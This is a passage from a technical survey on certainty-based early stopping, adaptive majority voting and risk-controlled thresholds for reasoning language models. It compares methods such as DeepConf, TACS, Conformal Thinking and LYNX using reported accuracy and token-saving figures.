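The choice of signal matters as well as its frequency. *GLOBE* (2026) compares "Wait", "Actually" and a signal based on the end-of-thinking marker. With each signal at its best position in the trace, 40% of trial answers prompted by the end-of-thinking signal passed the confidence test, compared with 27% for "Wait" and less than 13% for "Actually".

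Among trial answers that passed the test in the same analysis, the share that were correct fell from 78% to 45% after the first 800 tokens, while average confidence stayed at about 0.80. A fixed threshold therefore accepts a larger share of wrong answers later in a trace, probably because the traces still running by then came from harder questions.

### What the trial answers cost

Checking whether to stop uses few tokens when the answers are short. Li, He and colleagues counted an average of 149 per question for TRACE, or 2.2% of the total. In Hosseini and Nawathe's tests on Qwen3-4B, DEER's trial answers added 118 tokens per question but saved more than 2,000. The trial answers added 437 tokens on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which wrote "Wait" far more often.

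Token use grows quickly when each check does more. Think or Not generates several candidate answers at every sentence boundary and measures their entropy. On Qwen3-4B, it shortened the reasoning from 8,344 tokens to 6,595, but the candidates brought the total to 11,668, which is 40% more than full reasoning. Answer Convergence used 1,140 tokens on checks, over half as many as on the reasoning itself. For code, twenty trial programs of 300 tokens each would add 6,000 tokens, more than a full HumanEval trace.

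The model needs the whole trace so far as context to produce a trial answer, so generated tokens account for only part of the computation. A system that controls the model can store its computations for that text and reuse them, so each check adds little beyond the answer itself. Without that stored state, the model has to process the trace again at every check. For a trace of 10,000 tokens with a check every 500, that means processing 105,000 extra tokens in total.

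Checks also take time, since the reasoning pauses while the model writes its trial answer. Yang and colleagues propose generating the trial answer and the next stretch of reasoning in parallel. Even without this parallel generation, DEER cut the average time per question by 43–47% on two sets of math problems with short answers.

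## Deciding how many answers to sample

Besides stopping a single trace early, a system can run the same question many times and combine the answers. It then has to decide how many traces to generate, how much weight to give each one, and whether to finish weak traces.

### Voting until the answers agree

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, samples a fixed number of traces and returns the most common answer. Suppose 40% of a model's traces reach the right answer to a question, and three different wrong answers get 20% each. A single trace is wrong 60% of the time, but a vote among 100 is almost always right. If the other 60% all reached the same wrong answer, the vote would almost always be wrong, and adding more traces would make it even more likely to be wrong.

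Voting uses a lot of tokens. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. On the AIME 2025 problems, it scored 76.9% with one trace and 82.3% with a vote among 512. The votes used 401 million tokens for 30 problems, or about 13 million per problem. Most of the benefit comes with far fewer traces. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues found that going from 32 traces to 256 raised accuracy only from 78.27% to 78.71%, averaged over five models and three sets of questions.

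Adaptive voting stops sampling once the votes agree. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (Huang, Huang et al., 2025) describes a version of Adaptive-Consistency that samples until the leading answer's share of the votes passes a threshold. After one trace, that share is always 100%, so such a rule also needs a minimum number of traces. Early-Stopping Self-Consistency samples in small batches and stops when the answers within a batch agree.

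In the tests by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, Adaptive-Consistency almost exactly matched the accuracy of 256 votes with an average of 26 traces per question, but it used nearly three times as many tokens as a fixed 32 traces. It probably stopped quickly on easy questions, where traces are short, and kept sampling on hard ones, where they are long. A split vote therefore causes the same problem as low certainty in a single trace, because the model keeps generating tokens whether or not it can solve the question.

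Agreement also can't be measured until several traces have finished. Certainty signals are available from one trace, or part of one, so they could help a system sample fewer answers to easy questions, give better traces more weight, or stop weak traces early.

### Weighting votes and discarding them

The simplest way to use certainty is to add up the scores of the traces behind each answer, instead of counting the traces. Often the same answer still wins. In the earlier example from Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, one right trace with a score of 2 loses to four traces that give the same wrong answer and score 1 each. Using ranks as weights doesn't help either, because the right trace gets 5 points while the four wrong ones get 1, 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 10.

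Discarding the less certain traces before the vote does change the result. If only the most certain fifth is kept, the correct trace is the only one left, and its answer wins. But if a wrong trace had scored highest, its answer would have won instead. Filtering gives certainty far more influence than weighting does, including when certainty is misleading.

Real scores differ much less than 2 and 1. *CoRefine* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, 2026) measured token-level certainty in 12,060 traces by a DeepSeek model. Over the last 30% of each trace, certainty averaged 17.0 in traces that ended in a right answer and 15.5 in the others. With those averages as weights, 48 right votes would beat 52 wrong ones, by 816 to 806, but 47 would lose to 53. Weighting can therefore change the result only when the vote is nearly tied.

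Fu and colleagues tested voting among 512 traces across 23 combinations of model and question set. Plain voting averaged 83.0% accuracy, as did weighting each vote by the trace's average certainty. Keeping only the most certain 10% of traces raised the average to between 83.5% and 84.6%, depending on which part of the trace they used to measure certainty, but lowered it to 81.9% when they used only the first tenth.

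Filtering sometimes lowered accuracy substantially. When GPT-OSS-120B answered the 30 problems of HMMT 2025, another math competition, keeping only the 10% of answers with the highest average certainty reduced accuracy from 92.9% to 80.3%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to cases where the model is most certain of a wrong answer.

### How DeepConf works

DeepConf, a method from Fu and colleagues, filters traces while the model is still writing them, which saves tokens and also changes the vote.

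1. **Token confidence.** At every token, the system computes self-certainty, the average negative log probability of the 20 most likely tokens.
2. **Sliding window.** It averages this value over the most recent 2,048 tokens and updates the average as the trace grows.
3. **Lowest window.** A trace's score is the lowest average that any window reaches.
4. **Warm-up.** For each new question, the model writes 16 complete traces. The cautious setting, DeepConf-high, places the threshold at a level that about 90% of them stay above. The aggressive setting, DeepConf-low, places it where only about 10% do, which means one or two traces out of 16.
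5. **Online stop.** The model then writes further traces. As soon as a trace's current window falls below the threshold, the system stops it and gives it no vote.
6. **Weighted vote.** Each surviving trace adds its score to its answer's total. Sampling ends when one answer holds 95% of the total weight, or when the number of traces reaches a cap such as 512.

In symbols, if *Cₜ* is the confidence at token *t*, the score of a trace is

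$$C_{\text{least}}=\min_i\ \frac{1}{2048}\sum_{t=i-2047}^{i}C_t$$

The minimum reveals a low-confidence passage that an overall average would hide. Suppose a trace of 20,000 tokens has a confidence of 17 throughout, except for one stretch of 2,048 tokens at 12. Its overall average is about 16.5, but its lowest window is 12. Using the minimum also makes early stopping safe in one respect, because once a window falls below the threshold, nothing later can raise the trace's score, and the filter would have rejected the finished trace anyway.

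### What DeepConf saves

The table shows results on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 with a cap of 512 traces. Token counts are in millions for the whole set and include the unfinished traces.

| Model | Plain vote among 512 | DeepConf-high | DeepConf-low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5%, 277 | 82.8%, 199 | 78.1%, 131 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 82.3%, 401 | 81.4%, 237 | 86.4%, 124 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.1%, 243 | 80.2%, 161 | 80.2%, 114 |
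| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.4%, 626 | 95.3%, 318 | 96.1%, 121 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.1%, 323 | 97.0%, 142 | 97.9%, 49 |

The headline token saving of 84.7% comes from the last row. DeepConf-low still used as many tokens per problem there as about 78 complete traces, although a single trace already scored 91.8%. Across all 23 combinations, DeepConf-low saved between 44% and 85% of tokens. Its accuracy fell in seven of them, by at most 4.4 points, and stayed the same or rose in the rest.

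The paper's other headline figure, 99.9% accuracy on AIME 2025, comes from a separate experiment with GPT-OSS-120B. The model finished all 512 traces, and the system then kept the 10% with the highest certainty over their last 2,048 tokens. This saved no tokens. Plain voting scored 97.0%, so the improvement was less than one problem out of 30.

Much of DeepConf's saving comes from stopping when the votes agree, which plain voting can do too. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B used 200 million tokens when voting over a fixed number of answers. With DeepConf-low, stopping weak traces reduced this to 140 million, and also stopping at 95% agreement reduced it to 66 million. With DeepConf-high, stopping weak traces saved only 6 million tokens, while the agreement rule saved 106 million. Stopping weak traces helped more with DeepSeek-8B, cutting token use from 355 million to 151 million before the agreement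 rule applied.

Comparing against 512 fixed votes can also overstate the token savings, since a much smaller vote is often about as accurate. Fu and colleagues therefore also compared token use at equal accuracy. DeepConf-low typically used 19–96% fewer tokens on this measure. But in eight of the 20 combinations of model and math competition, it did not match plain voting's accuracy with fewer tokens at any cap they tried.

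### Early certainty for the number, late certainty for the votes

DeepConf uses the same score to stop traces and to weight them. Target-Aligned Certainty Scaling (TACS), by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, uses different parts of the trace for different decisions. It does this because certainty near the start mostly reflects how hard the question is, while the weaker evidence about a particular answer is near the end.

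TACS samples complete traces until 32 have qualified or until it has 256 in total. A trace qualifies if its average logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens passes a threshold, which the researchers set for each model on a separate math competition. TACS needs about 40 traces for a question if 80% of them qualify, and it usually reaches the cap of 256 if fewer than one in eight do.

TACS then takes a weighted vote over all the traces, including those that did not qualify. It ranks them by their average logit gap over the last 500 tokens and uses the rank as the weight, so among 40 traces the most certain counts 40 times as much as the least certain. Ranking spreads the weights much further apart than using raw scores such as 17.0 and 15.5 would.

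The researchers simulated all the methods on stored traces from five models.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens, relative to 256 traces (%) | Average number of traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vote, 32 traces | 78.27 | 12.5 | 32 |
| Fixed vote, 256 traces | 78.71 | 100 | 256 |
| Adaptive-Consistency | 78.65 | 36.3 | 26 |
| Early-Stopping Self-Consistency | 78.66 | 41.9 | 69 |
| DeepConf-low | 76.89 | 17.6 | 58 |
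| DeepConf-high | 79.00 | 55.5 | 114 |
| TACS | 79.54 | 17.6 | 44 |

TACS was more accurate than a fixed vote among 256 traces and used 82.4% fewer tokens, but early certainty contributed little to this result. A plain vote among the traces TACS chose was 78.44% accurate, only 0.17 points above a fixed vote among 32 traces, and used 41% more tokens. Most of the saving comes from sampling about 32 traces instead of 256, and the median number of traces was 32 for every model.

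The accuracy gain comes from the late weights, which added 1.10 points to TACS's own traces and 1.01 points to the full 256. The researchers don't report the accuracy of 32 fixed traces with the same weights. If the weights added a point there too, that simpler method would reach about 79.3% with 12.5% of the compute.

The gain also depends on the model. Accuracy rose from 79.6% to 81.8% for Qwen3-32B, stayed at 85.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, and fell from 91.4% to 90.9% for Gemma 4-26B. This fits the within-question figures, where certainty barely separates GPT-OSS-20B's right and wrong answers to the same question.

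### Certainty or length?

In that comparison, a fixed vote among 32 traces was more accurate than DeepConf-low and used less compute. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) offers a possible reason. Shorter traces are more often right, and DeepConf's score may mostly reflect trace length.

Mallappa used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to sample 16 traces for each of 500 problems from MATH500, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The table shows how well each score ranked correct traces above incorrect ones for the same problem.

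| Score | AUROC, MATH500 | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line that predicts a trace's score from the logarithm of its length, relative to other traces for the same problem, and subtracted the predicted score from the actual one. The remainder was no better than guessing.

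The minimum confidence in a trace tends to fall as the trace gets longer, even if nothing goes wrong. Similarly, the lowest of two dice rolls averages about 2.5, and the lowest of ten averages about 1.2, because ten rolls offer more chances of a low number. Averaging confidence over 2,048 tokens would nearly eliminate this effect if each token's confidence varied independently, but in real traces confidence drifts slowly up and down over long stretches, and averaging doesn't remove those drifts.

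Mallappa confirmed this within single traces. The lowest window fell by an average of 0.74 between 2,048 and 6,144 tokens into a MATH500 trace. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens of the same traces, which keeps their values but removes the slow drift, the lowest window fell by only 0.15.

DeepConf's stopping rule did not beat sampling fewer traces either. With half the compute of 16 traces, voting over fewer traces scored 90.0% on MATH500, while the best of the stopping rules, which included DeepConf's, scored 88.4%. On GSM8K, all of these methods scored within 0.6 points of each other. Cutting every trace at the same length did far worse than the stopping rules, because it removed long traces that would have reached the right answer.

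The audit covers one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and its conditions gave DeepConf little chance to help. The vote among 16 traces was right on 92.0% of the MATH500 problems, and at least one trace was right on 92.5%, so even a perfect filter could have raised accuracy by only half a percentage point. Many traces were also shorter than the window, including 75% of the answered ones on GSM8K, and for those the lowest window score is the average over the whole trace. By contrast, DeepSeek-8B's traces on AIME 2025 averaged about 26,000 tokens.

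On larger models, a plain vote over fewer answers cannot match some of DeepConf's results. DeepSeek-8B's plain vote on AIME 2024 levelled off at 86.7%, while DeepConf-low reached 92.5% with 78% fewer tokens. That gain is fewer than two problems out of 30, but the same model also gained 7.8 points on HMMT 2025.

Length might still explain these gains, since a filter that favors short traces will raise accuracy wherever short traces are more often right. Fu and colleagues compared their scores with plain voting but not with trace length. They found that filtering by certainty over the last 2,048 tokens did as well on average as filtering by the lowest window. This counts against a pure length effect, because certainty over the last 2,048 tokens doesn't fall automatically as a trace grows. But the ends of long traces could be less certain for other reasons, so only a test that controls for length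 on these larger models would settle the question.

### Deciding from a single trace

A vote needs several traces before it can show agreement. Huang and colleagues train a model to predict the agreement from one trace, a method they call Self-Calibration. The model answers each training question several times. After every answer *yᵢ*, the system asks "Is the answer correct? (Yes/No)" and records the probability *cᵢ* of "Yes". The target for an answer *y* is its share of the total confidence:

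$$\mathrm{SSC}(y)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Suppose three traces for 127 × 46 give 5842, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a fourth gives 5742 with a confidence of 0.6. The target for 5842 is 2.4/3.0, or 0.8, and the target for 5742 is 0.2. Training then moves the model's probability of "Yes" after each answer toward that answer's target. After training, checking an answer takes about as much computation as generating ten tokens.

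Training needs no answer key, because the targets come from the model's own answers. For the same reason, it can't correct a repeated error. If all four traces had given 5742, the model would have learned to be fully confident in that answer.

Self-Calibration lowered calibration error in all 18 combinations of three small models and six question sets, and it improved discrimination in 13. With the trained confidence scores, the system can either sample answers one at a time and accept the first whose confidence passes a threshold, or weight each answer's vote by its confidence. With an average of 16 samples, both methods raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MathQA, a set of math word problems, from 81.0% to 83.6%.

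Better calibration explains little of that gain. When Huang and colleagues scored the same answers with the *untrained* model's confidence, accuracy was already 83.4%. The two methods had identical accuracy in eight of nine comparisons at this budget, which suggests the system rarely stopped early and usually fell back on a weighted vote instead. The version published in 2026 as *CaTS* (Calibrated Test-Time Scaling) reports a rise on MathQA from 73.7% to the same 83.6%, so its larger gain comes from a lower starting point.

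Selective sampling uses the model's first trace to decide whether to sample more traces and take a vote. In *Learning When to Sample*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that reads a finished trace sentence by sentence and estimates how likely its answer is to be right. The network's inputs include the probability of each answer option after every sentence, the entropy of the tokens, and counts of hedging words. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, it samples up to ten traces and stops when they agree.

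This method used 71.7% fewer tokens than always sampling ten traces and 36.6% fewer than adaptive voting, with accuracy within half a point of both. The researchers trained the network only on medical exam questions, but it also worked on math and general knowledge after they reset the threshold. The thresholds they chose for GPT-OSS-20B ranged from 0.20 on math to 0.80 on general knowledge, so the network's estimates are not comparable across subjects. Each new subject therefore needs its own labeled examples. All four test sets were multiple choice.

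Jin and colleagues' CoRefine makes successive attempts instead of drawing independent samples. It reduces the model's certainty across a whole reasoning trace to 16 averages, which a small network uses to decide whether to accept the answer, recheck the reasoning or try a different approach. Each new attempt starts from a summary of the earlier ones. When the network confidently chose to accept an answer, the answer was right 92.6% of the time.

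Jin and colleagues report accuracy similar to or better than that of a vote among 512 traces, using an average of 2.7 attempts and about 190 times fewer tokens. Since 512 divided by 2.7 is about 190, the figure appears to compare numbers of attempts rather than tokens. The same calculation gives a factor of 12 against a vote among 32 traces. Waiting time fell by much less, up to 63%, because a system can generate the traces for a vote in parallel but has to make these attempts one after another.

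## Setting the stopping threshold and limiting errors

The fourth premise behind "stop when sure, continue when unsure" is that a threshold chosen on past questions also works on new ones. Someone has to set the threshold before the new questions arrive, and a value that works for one signal, model or task can be much too high or too low for another.

### Why 0.9 has no fixed meaning

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives an extreme example of how much the cutoff can depend on the certainty score. Chen and Li scored answers from one version of Qwen3-8B in two ways, with lower values meaning more certainty in both. The first score covered only the final boxed answer, while the second averaged over the most surprising tenth of the tokens in the whole written answer. With a target of wrong answers on at most 6.5% of problems, the cutoff was 0.0000022 for the first score and 1.837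 for the second.

The right threshold also depends on the task. Xiong and colleagues found that one model needed very different thresholds for math and general knowledge. Choosing a threshold is therefore no easier than choosing a budget. In Conformal Thinking, Wang and colleagues instead let the user choose an acceptable error rate and use labeled questions to find a threshold that meets it, an approach known as risk control.

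### From an error rate to a threshold

1. Run the model to the end on questions with known answers, recording its trial answer and certainty at every check.
2. For each candidate threshold, replay the stopping rule and count the questions on which it goes wrong.
3. Add a margin for sampling error.
4. Among the thresholds whose error rate plus margin stays under the target, take the one that uses the fewest tokens.

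Suppose a rule stops early on a wrong answer in 6 of 200 labeled questions. The observed error rate is 3%, but the sample may have been a lucky one. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that is large enough with probability 1 − δ:

$$\text{margin}=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The rule went wrong on 3% of the sample (*n* = 200). At 90% confidence (δ = 0.1), the margin is 7.6 percentage points, which puts the upper bound at 10.6%. The threshold therefore meets a 12% target but not a 10% one.

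Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide margin because it has to hold for any loss between 0 and 1. When each question counts as either an error or not, an exact binomial calculation gives a much smaller margin. If the true error rate were 5.2%, a sample of 200 would contain six errors or fewer about 10% of the time, so the upper bound at the same confidence is 5.2%. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) tested a learned stopping rule on 15 combinations of model and task with a 5% target. The rule saved 22.7% of tokens on average with the binomial calculation and 0.9% with Hoeffding's inequality.

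Both bounds apply to a single threshold chosen in advance. If someone runs independent tests on twenty unsafe thresholds, each with a 10% chance of passing by luck, at least one will pass 88% of the time. Tests on the same questions aren't independent, so the real figure is lower. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, the Hoeffding margin in the example grows from 7.6 points to 13.1, and the rule no longer meets the 12% target.

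Learn-then-Test, a general framework for choosing such settings, can avoid this division by testing thresholds in order, from the strictest to the most lenient, and stopping at the first that fails. An unsafe threshold can be accepted only if the first unsafe one passes its test, so the chance of a mistake is at most δ.

Any method is of little use with very few labeled questions. For a 5% error target at 95% confidence, Dong and colleagues' method needs at least 59 labeled questions, even if the rule makes no errors on them. The certainty signal can also be too coarse for fine control of the error rate. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), when the model stated its confidence in words, risk control on competition problems moved in steps because only a few thresholds changed the result.

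### Conformal Thinking's two exits

Besides the usual exit at an upper threshold, Conformal Thinking has a lower exit for unproductive traces, as CoDE-Stop does. Its lower threshold rises as the trace gets longer, so the model has to keep gaining certainty to be allowed to continue. After ω tokens of a budget of *B*, the lower threshold is

$$h(\omega)=l+\frac{u-l}{1+e^{-c(\omega-sB)}}$$

where *l* and *u* are its lowest and highest values, *s* is the share of the budget at which it is halfway between them, and *c* controls how steeply it rises. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, *l* = 0, *u* = 0.9, *s* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.001, the threshold is 0.04 after 2,000 tokens, 0.45 after 5,000 and 0.86 after 8,000. A trace whose certainty stays at 0.5 would end after about 5,200 tokens. A fixed lower threshold of 0.45 would never stop it.

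The upper exit's loss is 1 if it stops on a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The lower exit's loss is the share of trial answers, from the stopping point to the end of the budget, that would have been right. For example, if it ends a trace at the sixth of ten checks, and two of the five trial answers from the sixth check to the tenth would have been right, the loss is 2/5. If the model would never have solved the question, the loss from giving up is 0.

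The user sets a limit for each kind of loss. Wang and colleagues choose the upper threshold first, then the shape of the lower one. If several signals have a threshold that meets the limit, they pick the one that wastes the smallest share of the budget after the first correct trial answer.

Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on 1,011 AIME problems, using 50 for calibration and repeating the test with 40 random splits. With the Hoeffding margin, the average loss on new problems stayed below the limit. Without it, the loss exceeded the limit in many splits, especially for the lower threshold, which has extra parameters and so overfits more easily. With only 50 calibration problems, the margin at 90% confidence is 15 points, so no limit below 15% could be met. They also left out the correction for trying many thresholds, so the evidence that the limits held comes more from these tests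 than from the theory.

The lower exit helped more when more of the questions were too hard for the model. When the model could solve three quarters of them, the upper exit alone gave most of the saving. When at least half were too hard, many traces never reached the upper threshold and used the whole budget. Adding the lower exit then gave similar accuracy with fewer tokens.

No single signal was the most efficient at every error limit. On Qwen3-8B, the procedure consistently picked a probe. The comparison may overstate that probe's efficiency, because it was trained on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and the test set covers 1983 to 2025.

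### What counts as an error

The upper exit's loss includes wrong answers that the model would have given even if it had kept reasoning. *Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead limits how often stopping early changes the answer. After each step, a probe uses the model's activations to predict whether the current answer matches the one the model would give after using its full budget. Training the probe requires no answer key, because the labels come from comparing the model's own answers. The system averages the probe's output over ten steps and stops the reasoning when that average reaches a threshold set with Learn-then-Test.

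In one example, a model first reached the right answer at step 38 of 48, and the probe gave a 72% chance that the answer was final. The estimate fell to 48% as the model rechecked its work, then rose to 99% when it reached the same answer again at step 41.

The method used up to 60% fewer reasoning tokens without losing accuracy on questions from the same collection as the calibration questions. This test had only 50 questions, so each is worth two percentage points and a small error rate can't be confirmed precisely. A second probe, trained to predict whether the answer was right, was overconfident. Wu and colleagues attribute this to questions that the model never solves. These count as errors even after full reasoning, so there may be no threshold strict enough to meet the target.

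Dong and colleagues count an error only when the early answer is wrong and full reasoning would have been right, which isolates the harm done by stopping. They trained a small classifier to predict whether stopping would cause such an error, using the trial answer's confidence, its stability, the number of tokens so far and the frequency of words like "wait". On math problems with two Qwen3 models, it saved 3.6 to 9.7 points more than the same classifier trained to predict correctness.

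A fixed token budget that met the same 5% limit saved an average of 20.5% of tokens across all 15 settings, almost as much as the classifier's 22.7%. In 13 of them, the fixed budget saved more than a policy that could choose among four single signals, including trial-answer confidence. If a signal is sometimes high for a wrong answer that more reasoning would have corrected, only a very strict threshold can meet the limit, and such a threshold rarely stops reasoning early. A fixed budget also shortens every long trace on questions the model gets wrong anyway, where stopping does no harm by this definition.

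The classifier clearly beat the fixed budget on math with the Qwen3 models, saving 10.4 to 17.0 points more. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, it saved 4.4 to 14.3 points less. Monitoring certainty can therefore be worthwhile, but a fixed budget tuned on the same questions is harder to beat than full reasoning.

### LYNX and conformal prediction

Akgül and colleagues set the threshold for their probe, LYNX, with conformal prediction. This method scores past cases and finds a cutoff that a chosen share of them, say 95%, fall within. A new case of the same kind will then fall within the cutoff about 95% of the time, however the scores are distributed.

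In LYNX, the past cases are moments in a trace, such as a "wait", at which a trial answer would have been right. Each moment's score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probe's estimated probability that stopping is safe. The model stops at the first moment whose score is at or below the cutoff.

As written, this formula limits how often the rule rejects right moments, when it should limit how often the rule accepts wrong ones. If 95% of right moments have an estimate of at least 0.6, the rule will accept 95% of them, but any number of wrong moments could also score above 0.6. A higher confidence setting would also make the rule more lenient, whereas in the published results it makes the rule stricter. The worked examples describe a different rule, which stops only after ruling out "wrong" at the chosen level. That rule would fit the results and limit how often wrong moments are accepted.

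Even then, the limit would apply to each possible stopping point separately, and a trace has many. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) shows how large the combined error can be. Suppose ten checks each wrongly accept 5% of questions, but a different 5% each time. Every check meets a 5% limit on its own, yet stopping at the first acceptance gives a wrong answer on 50% of questions. Replaying the whole stopping rule on each labeled question, as in the steps above, avoids this problem because it counts one outcome per question.

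The table shows LYNX's results at the 95% setting. Akgül and colleagues calibrated each model's probe once, on competition math, and used it unchanged on all five sets.

| Questions | R1-Distill-1.5B accuracy, full → LYNX (%) | Tokens saved (%) | QwQ-32B accuracy, full → LYNX (%) | Tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.0 → 78.8 | 40 | 95.2 → 93.7 | 26 |
| MATH-500 | 68.0 → 76.2 | 36 | 91.0 → 90.8 | 22 |
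| AMC 2023 | 52.5 → 62.5 | 26 | 90.0 → 82.5 | 26 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 → 23.3 | 3 | 70.0 → 63.3 | 19 |
| CommonsenseQA | 40.5 → 40.4 | 11 | 84.6 → 84.9 | 25 |

The same setting raised accuracy by 10 points in one case and lowered it by 7.5 in another, although AMC has only 40 problems and AIME only 30. As in the DEER tests, some of the small model's gains may come from the cap on full traces, which was 13,000 tokens here. The paper's headline gain of "up to 12 points" on MATH-500 is a relative increase, and the actual rise is 8.2 points.

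### What the guarantee covers

A risk guarantee applies to the average over questions like the labeled ones, not to any single question or kind of question. For example, an average error rate of 5% could combine a 1% rate on the easiest four-fifths of the questions with a 21% rate on the hardest fifth.

The meaning of an error limit also depends on whether errors are counted as a share of all problems or only of submitted answers. Chen and Li use conformal risk control, a related method, to decide whether to submit a finished answer or withhold it. On Omni-MATH, a hard set of math problems, their 8-billion-parameter model submitted right answers to 16.7% of problems and wrong ones to 5.8%. This met the target of at most 6.5% of all problems, but about 26% of the submitted answers were wrong.

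Conformal risk control limits only the expected error, averaged over many calibration samples, so a particular sample can produce a threshold whose error exceeds the target. In Chen and Li's tests, the observed error rate met the target in 28 of 36 settings. Learn-then-Test gives the stronger guarantee that, with a stated probability such as 95%, the chosen threshold keeps the error within the target.

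### When the task changes

These guarantees all assume that new questions resemble the labeled ones. Dong and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by calibrating a rule on one task and using it on another with the same model. On the task used for calibration, the classifier lost at most 3.6% of questions on average. On a different task, it exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 pairs and lost 45% in the worst case. The fixed budget also exceeded the limit in 18 pairs, so reacting to each question's certainty did not make the rule more robust.

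Most failures came from moving a stopping rule to a task with longer traces. A classifier calibrated for Qwen3-8B on school math lost 21.6% of questions on competition math. Rules moved to tasks with shorter traces usually stopped too late and saved about half as many tokens as they could have. Recalibrating on the new task brought the average loss back under 5% in all 44 pairs.

Smaller tests also found error rates above the target when a method was calibrated on one kind of question and used on another. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) reports errors at several times the target for two models after calibration on an easier set and testing on a harder one. Using 25 labeled questions from the harder set brought errors back within the target. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) tests a method that keeps only the sound opening part of a reasoning trace. Its error rate reached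 14.8%, against a 5% target, when it was moved from plain arithmetic to word problems.

Wang and colleagues had better results, with losses that stayed under the limit when they moved thresholds between AIME and GPQA. The wide Hoeffding margin probably compensated for much of the difference between the benchmarks, but it also required more tokens. The loss from their lower threshold did exceed its limit when they calibrated on short traces and tested on long ones, because that threshold's shape depends on the expected trace length.

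A probe can also adapt during the trace. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) updates the probe after each step at which the model doesn't stop, treating that step as an example of unfinished reasoning. With a 10% error limit, this raised the tokens saved on MATH-500, which was not in the training data, from 24.8% with a fixed probe to 67.0%, and observed errors remained low. The formal guarantee still requires new questions to be similar to those used to set the threshold.

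Changing the model's settings can invalidate the guarantee, just as changing the questions can. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) shows that the guarantee may not hold even on identical questions if the new settings alter the distribution of scores. A provider that changes how its model runs could therefore invalidate a user's threshold without the user knowing.

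Such failures are hard to notice because a model that stops early never produces the answer it would have reached by continuing. Dong and colleagues recommend regularly running full reasoning on a labeled sample of real requests and recalibrating if the loss exceeds the limit.

### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

Accuracy treats a wrong answer and no answer alike. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, give one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining and a penalty *w* for a wrong answer. They use three settings: "Exam" with no penalty, "Jeopardy" with a penalty of 1 and "High-Stakes" with a penalty of 20. An answer with probability *p* of being right is worth *p* − *w*(1 − *p*) on average, so the model should answer only if

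$$p>\frac{w}{1+w}$$

This gives a threshold of 0% for Exam, 50% for Jeopardy and about 95% for High-Stakes, provided the certainty signal is a real probability.

The penalty also changes when to stop reasoning. Suppose a trial answer has a 70% chance of being right. After another 2,000 tokens, the model's answer will have either a 98% or a 42% chance of being right, with both outcomes equally likely. The average is still 70%, so the extra reasoning doesn't improve accuracy on average.

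| Setting | Best value now | Expected value after 2,000 tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Jeopardy | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| High-Stakes | 0 (abstain) | 0.29 | 0.29 |

If each token deducts 0.00001 from the score, the extra reasoning deducts 0.02. The model should stop now under Exam scoring and continue under the other two, where more reasoning helps it decide whether to answer at all. It can abstain if its chance of being correct falls to 42%. A penalty for wrong answers can also make it better to stop sooner, because a model that is unlikely ever to pass the 95% threshold can abstain immediately and use fewer tokens.

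Jurayj and colleagues tested two 32-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 with budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens. Under Exam scoring, the two models improved about equally as the budget grew. Under Jeopardy scoring, both models scored considerably higher when they answered only if their confidence was at least 0.95, and R1 then did much better than s1 at large budgets. Longer reasoning had made R1 more confident in its right answers, and plain accuracy doesn't measure confidence.

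Forcing a model to answer when its token budget runs out can raise accuracy but lower a score that penalizes wrong answers. Chen and Li tested their original 8-billion-parameter model on Omni-MATH with a cap of 4,096 tokens. When they let it run into the cap, it answered 10.0% of problems correctly and 1.7% incorrectly. When they forced an answer just before the cap, it answered 22.7% correctly and 18.7% incorrectly. Accuracy more than doubled, but the Jeopardy score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, fell from 8.3 points per hundred problems to 4.0.

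## Training models to report their certainty better

Developers usually train reasoning models with a form of exam scoring, in which a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The model attempts a question several times, a program compares each answer with the known one, and reinforcement learning makes the successful attempts more likely. A model with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores better on average by guessing than by saying "I don't know". If the prompt also asks for a confidence percentage, that number does not affect the reward, so training does not encourage the model to lower it when it is unsure.

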